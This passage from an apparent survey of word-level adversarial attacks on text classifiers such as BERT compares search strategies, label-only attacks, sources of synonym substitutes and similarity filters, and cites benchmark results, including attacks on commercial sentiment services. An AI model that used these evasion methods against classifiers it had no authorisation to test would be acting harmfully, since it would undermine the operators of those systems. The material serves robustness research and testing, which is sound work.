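| Greedy with ranking | W × T | 200 | 1,500 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 4,000 | 225,000 |
| Beam | b × W² × T | 32,000 | 1,800,000 |
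| Genetic | g × p × T | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 240,000 | 1,800,000 |

Real attacks make far fewer queries than this because they stop at the first success and the filters remove most candidates. But doubling the length of a text still doubles the work for a ranked search and quadruples it for beam search.

### The search benchmark

Yoo and colleagues measured the effect of the search method alone by comparing methods within the same search space. They tested five families of search: beam, greedy, greedy with a ranking, genetic and particle swarm. They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. They tested each of these five model-dataset pairs with three search spaces, for a total of 15 settings. The table below shows the attack success rates against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The last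 column covers only reviews on which every search succeeded.

| Search | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet | Words changed (word vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) | 8.2% |
| Gradient ranking | 33.2% (55) | 53.7% (94) | 77.6% (189) | 6.2% |
| Placeholder ranking | 33.2% (187) | 55.3% (232) | 92.3% (344) | 6.5% |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) | 6.9% |
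| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) | 4.4% |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) | 3.4% |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) | 3.2% |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) | 5.1% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) | 6.6% |

The search space matters more than the ranking. With word-vector candidates, the best search beats the worst by 17 points, while switching to HowNet candidates raises deletion ranking's result by 58 points. Not all of that gain comes from the candidates, because the filters differ too. All three spaces required the old and new word to be the same part of speech. The word-vector space also required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the two words, much stricter than TextFooler's threshold, and a BERTScore of at least 0.9 between the two texts.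 BERTScore compares texts through BERT's vectors for their words. The HowNet space had the BERTScore filter but no minimum similarity for individual words, and the WordNet space used a sentence encoder instead. No human raters labeled the altered texts, so some of the extra HowNet successes may be texts whose correct label changed.

Random order came much closer to the ranked attacks in Yoo and colleagues' experiments than in the original TextFooler experiments. On MR with WordNet candidates, it succeeded on 53.4% of reviews and deletion ranking on 54.0%. The TextFooler experiments held the share of changed words constant, so a search in a bad order used up its allowance on unimportant words. Yoo and colleagues let each search try every word before giving up, in which case order mostly affects how soon the search succeeds and how much it changes. HowNet is an exception, with a gap of about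 20 points on Yelp. This may be because each useless early change makes the text less similar to the original, which leaves less room for later changes before the filter rejects the text.

The population searches gained little from their extra queries. Averaged over the settings, excluding one outlier, particle swarm needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search of width 8 and had a success rate only 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm made more queries than this beam search in 11 of the 15 settings and had a higher success rate in one. Yoo and colleagues made both population searches check the filters after crossover. The original programs did not do this, so their success rates may be higher because they let through texts that break the rules. The PWWS ranking made more queries than plain greedy search in eight settings and succeeded slightly less often on average.

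Deletion ranking can do worse than plain greedy search on short texts. On MR reviews, with substitutes from word vectors, ranking succeeded on 17.0% and used 29 queries, while greedy search succeeded on 20.6% and used 35. With substitutes from HowNet, ranking succeeded on 53.6% and greedy search on 78.6%, but greedy search used 214 queries compared with 59 for ranking. On the nine-word sentences of SNLI, with word vectors, ranking used 22 queries and greedy search used seven.

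### When the attacker sees only the label

None of these scores is available when the victim model returns only a label. Label-only attacks instead start from a heavily altered text that already fools the model and bring it as close to the original as they can:

maximise Sim(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ y

The attacker can compute the similarity with a sentence encoder at home, so only the condition on the label costs queries.

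*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that chooses which words to change in three stages. It first replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label flips, changing up to 30% of the text. It then tests which original words can be restored without bringing back the correct label, and restores them one by one, starting with those that most increase similarity to the original. Finally, a genetic algorithm maximizes that similarity by restoring more words and looking for closer synonyms, discarding every text that the model classifies correctly.

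On IMDB reviews that fooled BERT, the random start changed 20.1% of the words, and the text had a similarity of 0.60 to the original. Restoring words reduced the changes to 6.0%, and the genetic stage reduced them to 3.1%, with a similarity of 0.89. On MR, the complete attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.4% and changed 10.7% of the words. TextFooler, which had full access to the classifier's scores, reduced accuracy to 11.5% and changed 16.7% of the words.

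This attack does better than TextFooler despite having less information, partly because TextFooler stops at its first success, while this attack goes on improving the text for up to 100 rounds. It also has no minimum similarity, so its search space is larger. Maheshwary and colleagues don't report query counts, so we don't know how many queries the improvement takes. Some of the attack's successes are also doubtful. In an entailment example, it changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the second sentence, and the model stopped treating that sentence as a consequence of the first, which was arguably correct.

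Later papers, which call this attack HLGA or HLBB, tried to make it cheaper. Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, argue that a genetic search must spend many queries on building a population before it can improve anything. *HQA-Attack* (2024) makes the same complaint and adds that such searches easily get stuck. TextHoaxer keeps only one altered text and represents it as a table P with one row per word, where each row is the shift from the original word's vector to that of its replacement. The method nudges the table in a random direction, turns the result back into real synonyms and checks whether the new text is more similar to the original. From that change it estimates which way to move P so as to reduce

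λ₁ × (−similarity) + λ₂ × (sum of the squared shifts) + λ₃ × (sum of the shift sizes)

The second term favours close synonyms, and the third pushes small shifts to zero, which restores the original words. The constants λ set the balance between the terms. On MR with BERT, under a tight query limit, TextHoaxer reached a similarity of 0.67 and changed 11.9% of the words, compared with 0.63 and 14.5% for the genetic attack.

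A simpler method from 2023, *SSPAttack* by Liu, Xu and colleagues, did better still. It restores whatever original words it can, then improves the remaining replacements one at a time. For each word, it samples five synonyms and looks for one that keeps the label wrong, which becomes an anchor. To avoid going through the whole list, it then tests only synonyms near the anchor, starting with those closest to the original word, and takes the first that works. On MR it reached a similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for TextHoaxer and 0.65 for the genetic attack. On IMDB it beat both at every budget tested from 100 to 1,000 queries.

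Liu and colleagues also attacked the sentiment services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, with 100 film reviews and 750 queries for each. Their altered reviews had similarities to the originals of 0.80 and 0.84, compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for TextHoaxer. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) returns to ranking words by importance, which it learns from the substitutions that flip the label.

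In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the random start decided whether an attack succeeded, so every method left BERT with the same 1.0% accuracy on MR. Success rate therefore cannot distinguish these attacks. They differ only in how close to the original text they get within the budget.

### Cheaper rankings and a newer genetic search

A tester with score access can use fewer queries on long texts by changing how the attack ranks words. Ranking by deletion takes 215 queries on an average IMDB review before the attack replaces any word. BinarySelect, a 2025 method, removes half of the text at a time, continues with the half whose removal weakens the prediction more, and reaches a single word after about 16 queries. That word isn't always the most important one, and the attack has to search again for the next.

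*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two approaches. Hybrid Select splits the text into two, three or six parts and keeps splitting the most important part until it is at most 10% of the original length. It then tests the words in that part one by one. A variant splits at sentence boundaries first. Dynamic Select chooses the number of parts based on the length of the text, using whatever worked best on a separate set of texts.

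In attacks on DistilBERT using IMDB, deleting words one by one took 425 queries per successful attack, BinarySelect took 484, and the sentence variant of Hybrid Select took 362. All three had success rates of 98% or 99%. Belde and colleagues report that Hybrid Select reduces queries by up to 25.82%, and their example is the drop from BinarySelect's 484 to 362. Compared with one-by-one deletion, which most attacks use, the reduction is 15%. Hybrid Select also changed 9% of the words, compared with 7% for deletion.

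The savings vary by model. Against GPT-2, the best variant needed 28% fewer queries than deletion on the same reviews, but against Llama 3, a much larger language model, it needed only 3% fewer (415 instead of 430). On film reviews of about 20 words, Hybrid Select cut the queries against DistilBERT from 50 to 38. The new methods made at most a quarter as many queries as PWWS and another attack, CLARE, but changed two to four times as many words.

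GAversary, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses more queries instead. It is a genetic algorithm like that of Alzantot and colleagues, but each member of its population starts with up to five changes, and its candidate replacements depend on context. To replace a word, it estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side, and its candidates are the words nearest to that vector. It does not filter candidates by part of speech or similarity.

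| BERT on MR, 84.2% before the attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (gradient ranking, word vectors) | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE (masked language model) | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

GAversary's lead was smaller on AG News, where BERT kept 73.2% accuracy under GAversary and 81.6% under BAE. The comparison does not show that genetic search is better, because the three attacks also differ in candidates and filters, and Singh and colleagues did not run beam search or particle swarm in the same search space. The missing filters led to awkward substitutions. In one review, GAversary replaced "dramatic" with "whopping", producing "naturally whopping piece of low-budget filmmaking". In another, it replaced "the" with "per", although the method is supposed to leave such words alone. The paper also gives the population size as 60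 in one place and 20 in another, which matters to anyone repeating the test.

### Matching the search to the budget

For texts of one or two sentences, beam search is the best choice when the attacker can see the model's scores. Against BERT on MR, a beam width of 8 took between 175 and 632 queries per success, depending on the search space, and its success rate was either higher than particle swarm's or within about a point of it. If the budget is below about 100 queries, greedy search achieves most of beam search's success rate when the filters leave few candidates.

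Longer texts need a ranking unless the number of queries hardly matters. A few hundred queries are enough for deletion or placeholder scores on a Yelp review, and Hybrid Select may need fewer. Deletion cannot finish its ranking with fewer queries than the text has words. In that case, a developer testing their own model should use gradients, which needed only 55 queries on Yelp with word vectors and succeeded almost as often. Without gradients, random order is a reasonable fallback when very few queries are allowed.

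With several thousand queries per text, a tester can also run beam search on long reviews, and tens of thousands are enough for particle swarm, which found the most adversarial examples on Yelp in all three spaces. The tester can avoid many of these queries by running a ranked attack on every text first and using beam search or particle swarm only on the texts that survive. With WordNet candidates on Yelp, the ranked attack would have succeeded on more than half of the reviews.

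When an attack can see only the predicted label, its initial random substitutions usually flip that label within a few dozen queries, and it uses the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. SSPAttack is the better-supported choice for budgets of 100 to 1,000 queries. Genetic search suits larger budgets because it must first build a population.

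## Finding candidates in dictionaries, word vectors and masked language models

A search can only find adversarial examples among the candidates it is given. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) points out that generating candidates and searching through them are independent steps, so any source of candidates works with any search method. Before large language models, most attacks took their candidates from dictionaries, adjusted word vectors or masked language models. Dictionaries and adjusted vectors contain information about which words mean the same but don't account for the sentence, while masked language models use the sentence to suggest words that may not be synonyms of the original.

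### WordNet

WordNet is a large database of English words that groups them into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and for that sense WordNet lists one synonym, "commend". For another sense, to push for something, it lists "urge" and "advocate", but "I highly urge it" would be unnatural in a review.

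PWWS, the attack by Ren and colleagues, ignores this division and pools the synonyms from all senses of a word. This gives it more words to try, but many of them don't fit. Chiang and Lee found that about three quarters of the replacements in a set of altered news items came from the wrong sense. This figure is approximate because they used an automatic tool to identify the senses.

The examples in Ren and colleagues' paper vary in quality. Replacing "nuclear shock" with "atomic shock" is fine, but replacing "publishing tools" with "publication tools" is clumsy. In a favourable review, changing "this movie was funny as hell" to "laughable as hell" switched the classifier's prediction to negative. The review ends by recommending the film, so its label is still positive, but "laughable" is usually an insult, which makes the new prediction somewhat justified.

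WordNet also has few synonyms for most words and none for many proper nouns, so PWWS replaces a name with the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts of the correct class. In topic classification, this could replace a software company with a football club, since both are organisations, and a human reader might then change their mind about the topic too. The PWWS recipe in TextAttack uses only the WordNet swap, so its results are not directly comparable with those in the paper.

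Replacing words one at a time also breaks up fixed phrases. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, show "New York" turning into "Fresh York" and "primary school" into "major school". Their attack first checks whether WordNet has synonyms for a pair of neighbouring words, so that "high school" can become "secondary school". If it finds none, it looks for candidates for each word separately. This prevents nonsense like "Fresh York", but the replacement isn't always a synonym. One of their examples replaces "machine learning" with "data mining".

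### HowNet

HowNet describes what words mean instead of listing their synonyms. It labels each sense of over 100,000 English and Chinese words with sememes, basic units of meaning chosen from a fixed set of about 2,000. The sememes of "apple" include "fruit" and "computer".

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to pair HowNet with particle swarm search. In its attack, one word can replace another if any sense of the first has the same sememes as any sense of the second. The attack doesn't check which sense the text uses, so it can make the same kind of mistake as PWWS. It handles grammar more carefully, replacing only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and only with words of the same part of speech. It also reduces each word to its base form before looking it up and restores the ending afterwards, so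 "walked" could become "strolled" but not "stroll".

HowNet supplies far more candidates than WordNet. For "pie" in the phrase "breaks the pie dish", WordNet had no synonyms, while HowNet gave 63 candidates, including "cake", "pizza", "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate. These five are all foods, and a film review would keep its label if "pie" became "pizza", but "ham" does not mean "pie". HowNet describes its many words with only about 2,000 sememes, so it often gives the same description to things that are merely similar.

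Zang and colleagues tested several candidate sources with the same search, so their results can be compared fairly directly. The table shows the success rates of a greedy search against BERT. The first row uses the candidates from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack.

| Source | Candidates per word (SST-2) | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors and language model | 3.3 | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
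| WordNet | 3.1 | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| HowNet | 11.0 | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |

The greedy search results are the safest to use, because the paper prints identical figures for two other combinations (word vectors with particle swarm, and HowNet with the genetic search), and one of those rows is probably a copying error.

HowNet leads partly because it offers more candidates, but that can't be why WordNet beat the word vectors on SST-2, where WordNet had slightly fewer. WordNet's synonyms for the wrong sense of a word may change the meaning more and so fool the model more often.

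Zang and colleagues checked validity by having people label 200 altered SST-2 reviews from each full attack. For the reviews that fooled BERT, people chose the original label for 72.0% with HowNet, 66.5% with WordNet and 74.5% with word vectors. These differences were not statistically significant, and people chose the original label for only 90% of unaltered reviews. When the researchers loosened the limits on the word vectors, the success rate on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but validity fell to 56.5%. The HowNet attack, which used a stronger search, had a success rate of 91.2% and validity of 72.0%. HowNet therefore seems to be a better source of extra candidates than more distant word-vector neighbours.

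### Counter-fitted vectors

Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms. Programs learn them from large amounts of text, on the principle that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. But opposites also appear in similar contexts. People use "expensive" and "inexpensive" in almost the same sentences about restaurants, for example. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attack that replaced "expensive" with "inexpensive" could turn a complaint about prices into praise.

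Counter-fitting starts from existing vectors and moves them to fit lists of known synonyms and antonyms. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. If d is a distance before the adjustment and d′ the same distance afterwards, the method tries to make this total as small as possible:

Σ over antonyms of max(0, 1 − d′) + Σ over synonyms of d′ + Σ over neighbours of max(0, d′ − d)

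The first sum pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles, where the distance is 1 and the penalty disappears. Suppose "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a similarity of 0.7. Their distance is 0.3, which adds a penalty of 0.7. The second sum pulls synonyms together. If "expensive" and "costly" have a similarity of 0.6, their distance of 0.4 is the penalty. The third sum adds a penalty when words that started as close neighbours drift apart, which preserves most of the information from text in the original vectors.

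Mrkšić and colleagues used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words common in film and television subtitles. The synonyms came from a database of paraphrases, and the antonyms came from that database and WordNet. The adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

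Counter-fitting can also correct pairs that are on neither list, because moving one word also moves the words near it. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 of the word pairs for which a different set of vectors had given the least accurate similarity scores. Counter-fitting fixed eight, and five of those were on neither list. But "bride" and "groom" stayed too close together, as did "breakfast" and "dinner". A later paper, *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), criticises the method for moving each listed pair without considering how the two words relate to all the others.

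For an attack, the adjusted vectors have three further weaknesses:

- **They ignore context.** As with "dull" in the TextFooler example, a neighbour may belong to the wrong sense. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, point out that "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor" may become "broke". In the "pie" example of Zang and colleagues, the candidates from vectors included "shoemaker", probably because "cobbler" means both a fruit dessert and someone who mends shoes.
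- **Related words remain close.** After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC". "Afford" is a neighbour of "expensive" although it is a verb, which is one reason why TextFooler checks the part of speech.
- **The vocabulary is fixed.** TextFooler cannot replace "cybersecurity" because the word has no vector.

Researchers also disagree about how many neighbours to accept. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) use counter-fitted vectors to group synonyms for a defence. They settled on at most ten synonyms per word, compared with TextFooler's 50.

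### Masking the word or leaving it visible

A masked language model such as BERT learns by filling gaps in text. Given a sentence with one word hidden, it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. An attack can use the most probable words as candidates. These usually fit the grammar and the surrounding words, so "broke" is an unlikely candidate for describing restaurant service.

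A masked language model can suggest a word that fits the gap but differs in meaning from the original. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I like the cat". If the attack hides "cat", the remaining words don't show which animal the writer meant, and "I like the dog" is just as fluent.

BERT-Attack therefore gives BERT the complete sentence, with the original word visible, and takes the highest-ranked predictions at each position. These predictions depend on the original word as well as the context, which makes "dog" less likely but doesn't rule it out. Chiang and Lee found that leaving the word visible produced more true synonyms than masking it, but both methods produced very few.

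Leaving words visible also takes less computation, because BERT-Attack gets the candidates for every position in the text from one run of BERT, whereas masking takes a separate run for each word. But all the candidates fit the original text, so they may not fit once the attack has replaced nearby words.

BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan introduced at about the same time, masks the word. Its pseudocode replaces the word with a mask before BERT makes its predictions. BERT-Attack leaves the word visible, and Li, Ma and colleagues state that they "do not mask the chosen word". Chiang and Lee describe the two methods the other way round, perhaps because BERT-Attack does mask words when it ranks them by importance. Their figures for masking therefore apply to BAE, and their figures for visible words apply to BERT-Attack.

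### Word pieces and antonyms in BERT-Attack

BERT's vocabulary has only about 30,000 entries, so BERT splits rarer words into pieces. It might split "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". It then predicts a replacement for each piece rather than for the whole word.

When BERT splits a word into pieces, BERT-Attack combines the predictions for each piece. If a word has t pieces and BERT supplies K candidates for each, there are K^t combinations. With K = 48, the number used in the paper, a word of two pieces has 2,304 combinations and a word of three has 110,592. The attack joins each combination into a word, uses BERT to calculate its perplexity, and keeps the K combinations with the lowest values. On Yelp, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 5.1% with this step and 7.1% when the attack skipped words that BERT splits.

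The number of combinations can make the attack very slow, so the recipe in TextAttack uses 8 candidates by default instead of 48. A word split into three pieces then has 512 combinations. But Li, Ma and colleagues found that more candidates gave a higher success rate, so BERT-Attack with the library's default settings is probably weaker than the published attack.

Antonyms are a bigger problem. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "the food was good", BERT may predict "bad" in place of "good". As with ordinary word vectors, this happens because BERT learns from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites share most of their contexts. Such a swap reverses the correct label of a review, so both BERT-Attack and BAE use counter-fitted vectors to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks.

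Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated words after filtering, and they describe using the filter only for sentiment. Antonyms matter less in topic classification, since an article about falling share prices is still business news if the prices rise, but in textual entailment an antonym can easily change the correct answer. Three people labelled 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, and the majority chose the correct label for 85% of altered IMDB reviews, compared with 91% of the originals. On MNLI, an entailment dataset, the figure fell from 90% to 70%. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to words shared by the two sentences in a pair, but the lack of antonym checks may have contributed.

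Masked language models also need enough context. SNLI sentences of about eight words had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.40 after BERT-Attack altered them, compared with 0.45 for those altered by TextFooler. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest adding ordinary synonym replacement for very short texts.

### Replacing and inserting words with BAE

BAE takes BERT's 50 most probable words for a mask and removes stop words. For replacements, it also removes words that are a different part of speech from the original word. It then requires a similarity of at least 0.8 between the altered text and the original. Otherwise it works much like TextFooler, ranking words by the effect of deleting them and replacing them one by one. It can also insert a word by adding a mask next to an existing word. The table shows its four modes against BERT on MR, where accuracy was 85.3% before the attack.

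| Attack | Change at each chosen word | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | replace it | 30.7% |
| BAE-R | replace it | 44.1% |
| BAE-I | insert a word before or after it | 32.1% |
| BAE-R/I | replace it or insert a word beside it | 20.3% |
| BAE-R+I | replace it, then insert a word beside it | 19.2% |

Garg and Ramakrishnan report that TextFooler is "sometimes" stronger than BAE-R against BERT, but it was stronger on six of their seven datasets. BAE's advantage on BERT comes mainly from inserting words, so a paper that reports a "BAE" result should say which mode it used. TextAttack's BAE recipe only replaces words.

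Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BAE-R does worse on BERT because the attacker and the victim started out as the same model, so the replacement words don't change the classifier's internal calculations much. Another possible reason is that words that fit the context well are less disruptive. BAE-R's replacements read better than TextFooler's. TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE-R produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". On three datasets, annotators identified the correct sentiment of 84% to 85% of the BAE-R texts and 79% to 83% of the TextFooler texts.

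Insertion makes the attack stronger, but annotators found the BAE-R+I texts less natural than the BAE-R texts. A sentence encoder still rated the BAE-R+I texts as more similar to the originals. Inserting a word leaves all the original words in place, which keeps the similarity score high even if the added word changes the meaning.

### CLARE

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced CLARE, which can change the text in three ways. Each one places a mask and has a language model fill it:

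- **Replace** masks one word, so "The movie is fantastic" can become "The movie is amazing".
- **Insert** adds a mask after a word, so "I recommend" can become "I highly recommend".
- **Merge** puts a single mask in place of two neighbouring words, so "New York" can become "York" or "Seattle". It applies only to noun phrases.

CLARE fills the masks with a small version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. It keeps a candidate only if the model gives it a high enough probability and the altered text stays similar enough to the original. It then selects the most damaging change at each position and applies these changes in descending order of damage until the label flips. Comparing the actual changes is more thorough than choosing positions before replacement words, as BERT-Attack and BAE do, but it takes many queries.

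On AG News, with BERT as the victim model, it outperformed the other attacks:

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Added grammar errors per text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CLARE, replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.17 | 0.76 |

Most of CLARE's lead over BERT-Attack comes from combining the three operations. Removing the probability limit raised the success rate to 95.7%, but lowered similarity to 0.61 and made the attack add about four times as many grammar errors.

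Using RoBERTa instead of BERT to fill the masks hardly changed the success rate. With BERT, CLARE still succeeded on 78.4% of the texts but had to change 8.3% of the words. This weakly supports the idea that BERT is a poor source of candidates for attacking itself.

CLARE's output is fluent but often changes what the text says. In one news item, "live television" became "cable television", which changes the facts but not the topic. In an entailment example, "nothing happened" became "nothing unexpected happened", which allows that something did happen. When people compared 300 pairs of altered news items, they judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56% of answers and TextFooler's in 16%. But they chose the dataset's label about equally often for both, 68% for CLARE and 70% for TextFooler. They chose it for only 71% of the originals, because some topics overlap, so this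 test could hardly have shown a difference.

### What the comparison with TextFooler can show

Li, Ma and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler on the same datasets. BERT was the victim model.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 0.77 |
| | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 | 0.74 |
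| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.86 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 | 0.63 |
| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 0.57 |

The TextFooler figures for Yelp differ slightly from Jin and colleagues' figures above, but the gap is large with either set. BERT-Attack lowered accuracy a little further than TextFooler while changing about a third as many words on Yelp and using about a third as many queries.

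This makes BERT-Attack the more efficient recipe, but it doesn't prove that a masked language model is the better source of candidates, because the attacks differ in other ways. BERT-Attack drops TextFooler's part-of-speech check and its minimum similarity between individual words, so more damaging words get through and the attack needs fewer changes. It also stops at the first candidate that flips the label, which by itself saves queries, whereas TextFooler tests the remaining candidates for that word and picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. The attacks also score words differently, since BERT-Attack masks each word and TextFooler deletes it.

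Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem in their search benchmark by keeping the candidates and filters fixed while they changed the search. To test the effect of the candidate source instead, a tester would keep TextFooler's search and filters and replace only its word vectors with BERT's predictions.

The next table compares the sources before any filtering, except where it names an attack.

| Source | Use of context | Word sense | Inflection | Antonym risk | Cost |
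|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | none | separate synonym sets, which PWWS pools | base forms, so the attack must restore endings | low | dictionary lookup |
| HowNet | none | separate labels, but any matching sense is enough | Zang and colleagues restore endings | low | dictionary lookup |
| Counter-fitted vectors | none | one vector for all senses | separate vector for each form, so wrong forms appear | low, but some opposites stay close | neighbour search, which can run once in advance |
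| Masked language model, word hidden | words on both sides | context only, original word unknown | usually fits the sentence | high | one model run per position |
| Masked language model, word visible | words on both sides and the original word | context and original word | usually fits the sentence | high | one model run per text, plus extra runs for split words |

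## Filtering the substitutions and checking that they are valid

All these sources produce many words that would spoil the text, so an attack uses filters to reject them. The filters affect the success rate at least as much as the search does. They are also imperfect, so testers need people to judge how many of the reported successes are valid.

### The filters one by one

The table lists the main filters of eight attacks, mostly as Chiang and Lee describe them. A2T dates from 2021, and TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built for their 2020 re-evaluation. All similarities are cosine similarities.

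| Attack | Minimum similarity of the two words | Minimum similarity of the two texts | Text compared | Other filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 0.75 | none | | language model, cap on words changed |
| PWWS | none | none | | stop words only |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15-word window | part of speech |
| BERT-Attack | none | at most 0.7, depending on the dataset | whole text | at most 40% of words changed |
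| BAE | none | 0.936 | 15-word window | part of speech |
| CLARE | none | 0.7 | 15-word window | probability in context |
| A2T | 0.8 | 0.9 | 15-word window | part of speech |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98 | 15-word window | part of speech, grammar checker |

The list of stop words, which the attack is not allowed to replace, can miss words that matter. TextFooler turned "always watchable yet hardly memorable" into "always watchable yet just memorable" because the list doesn't include "hardly", which works as a negation. In one news item, PWWS replaced the article "A" with "amp", which WordNet gives as a synonym for "A" as the symbol of the ampere, possibly because the list contained only the lower-case "a".

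Requiring each substitute to have the same **part of speech** as the original word removes some ungrammatical candidates, but it doesn't ensure that the meaning is preserved. TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and both replacements have the same part of speech as the words they replaced.

**Word-vector similarity.** Instead of setting a minimum similarity, some attacks limit the distance between the two words' counter-fitted vectors, which comes to the same thing. If both vectors have length 1 and θ is the angle between them, then

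squared distance = 2 − 2 cos θ

The genetic attack allows a squared distance of up to 0.5, so it requires a cosine of at least 0.75. This is stricter than TextFooler's minimum cosine of 0.5.

Chiang and Lee tested how well this similarity separates real synonyms, meaning those that WordNet lists for the sense used in the text, from other replacements. Their measure combines the share of accepted words that are real synonyms with the share of real synonyms that are accepted, over all possible thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The filter scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word, such as "voted" for "vote", it scored 0.43, worse than guessing, so raising the threshold favours wrong word forms over real synonyms.

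**Sentence-encoder similarity.** Changing one word barely changes the encoder's vector for a 200-word review, so most attacks compare only the changed word and the seven words on either side. TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE use the Universal Sentence Encoder, while A2T and TFAdjusted use BERT-based encoders, so a threshold of 0.9 does not mean the same thing in every row of the table.

The version of the text that the filter compares against also matters. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, measured how much TextFooler gains by comparing each new version with the previous one instead of the original. They ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 news items and 1,000 short Yelp reviews.

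| TextFooler's filters | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence filter | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Standard recipe | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Same thresholds, compared with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Words at least 0.7, texts at least 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Words at least 0.8, texts at least 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The standard sentence filter removes very little. Comparing with the original text, with all thresholds unchanged, removed more than two thirds of the successful attacks on AG News.

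Even then, the encoder measures meaning poorly. Chiang and Lee took news items that TextFooler had altered and tried different kinds of words in the positions it had changed. Replacing up to ten words with random common words still left an average similarity of roughly 0.80 or more, which would pass CLARE's filter. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Chiang and Lee suggest that encoders do not learn to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

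TFAdjusted checks grammar with LanguageTool, a free proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules for English, and rejects any swap that adds an error. This catches many mistakes that people rarely make. In 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler and the genetic attack, LanguageTool found 294 cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", compared with 20 in the originals.

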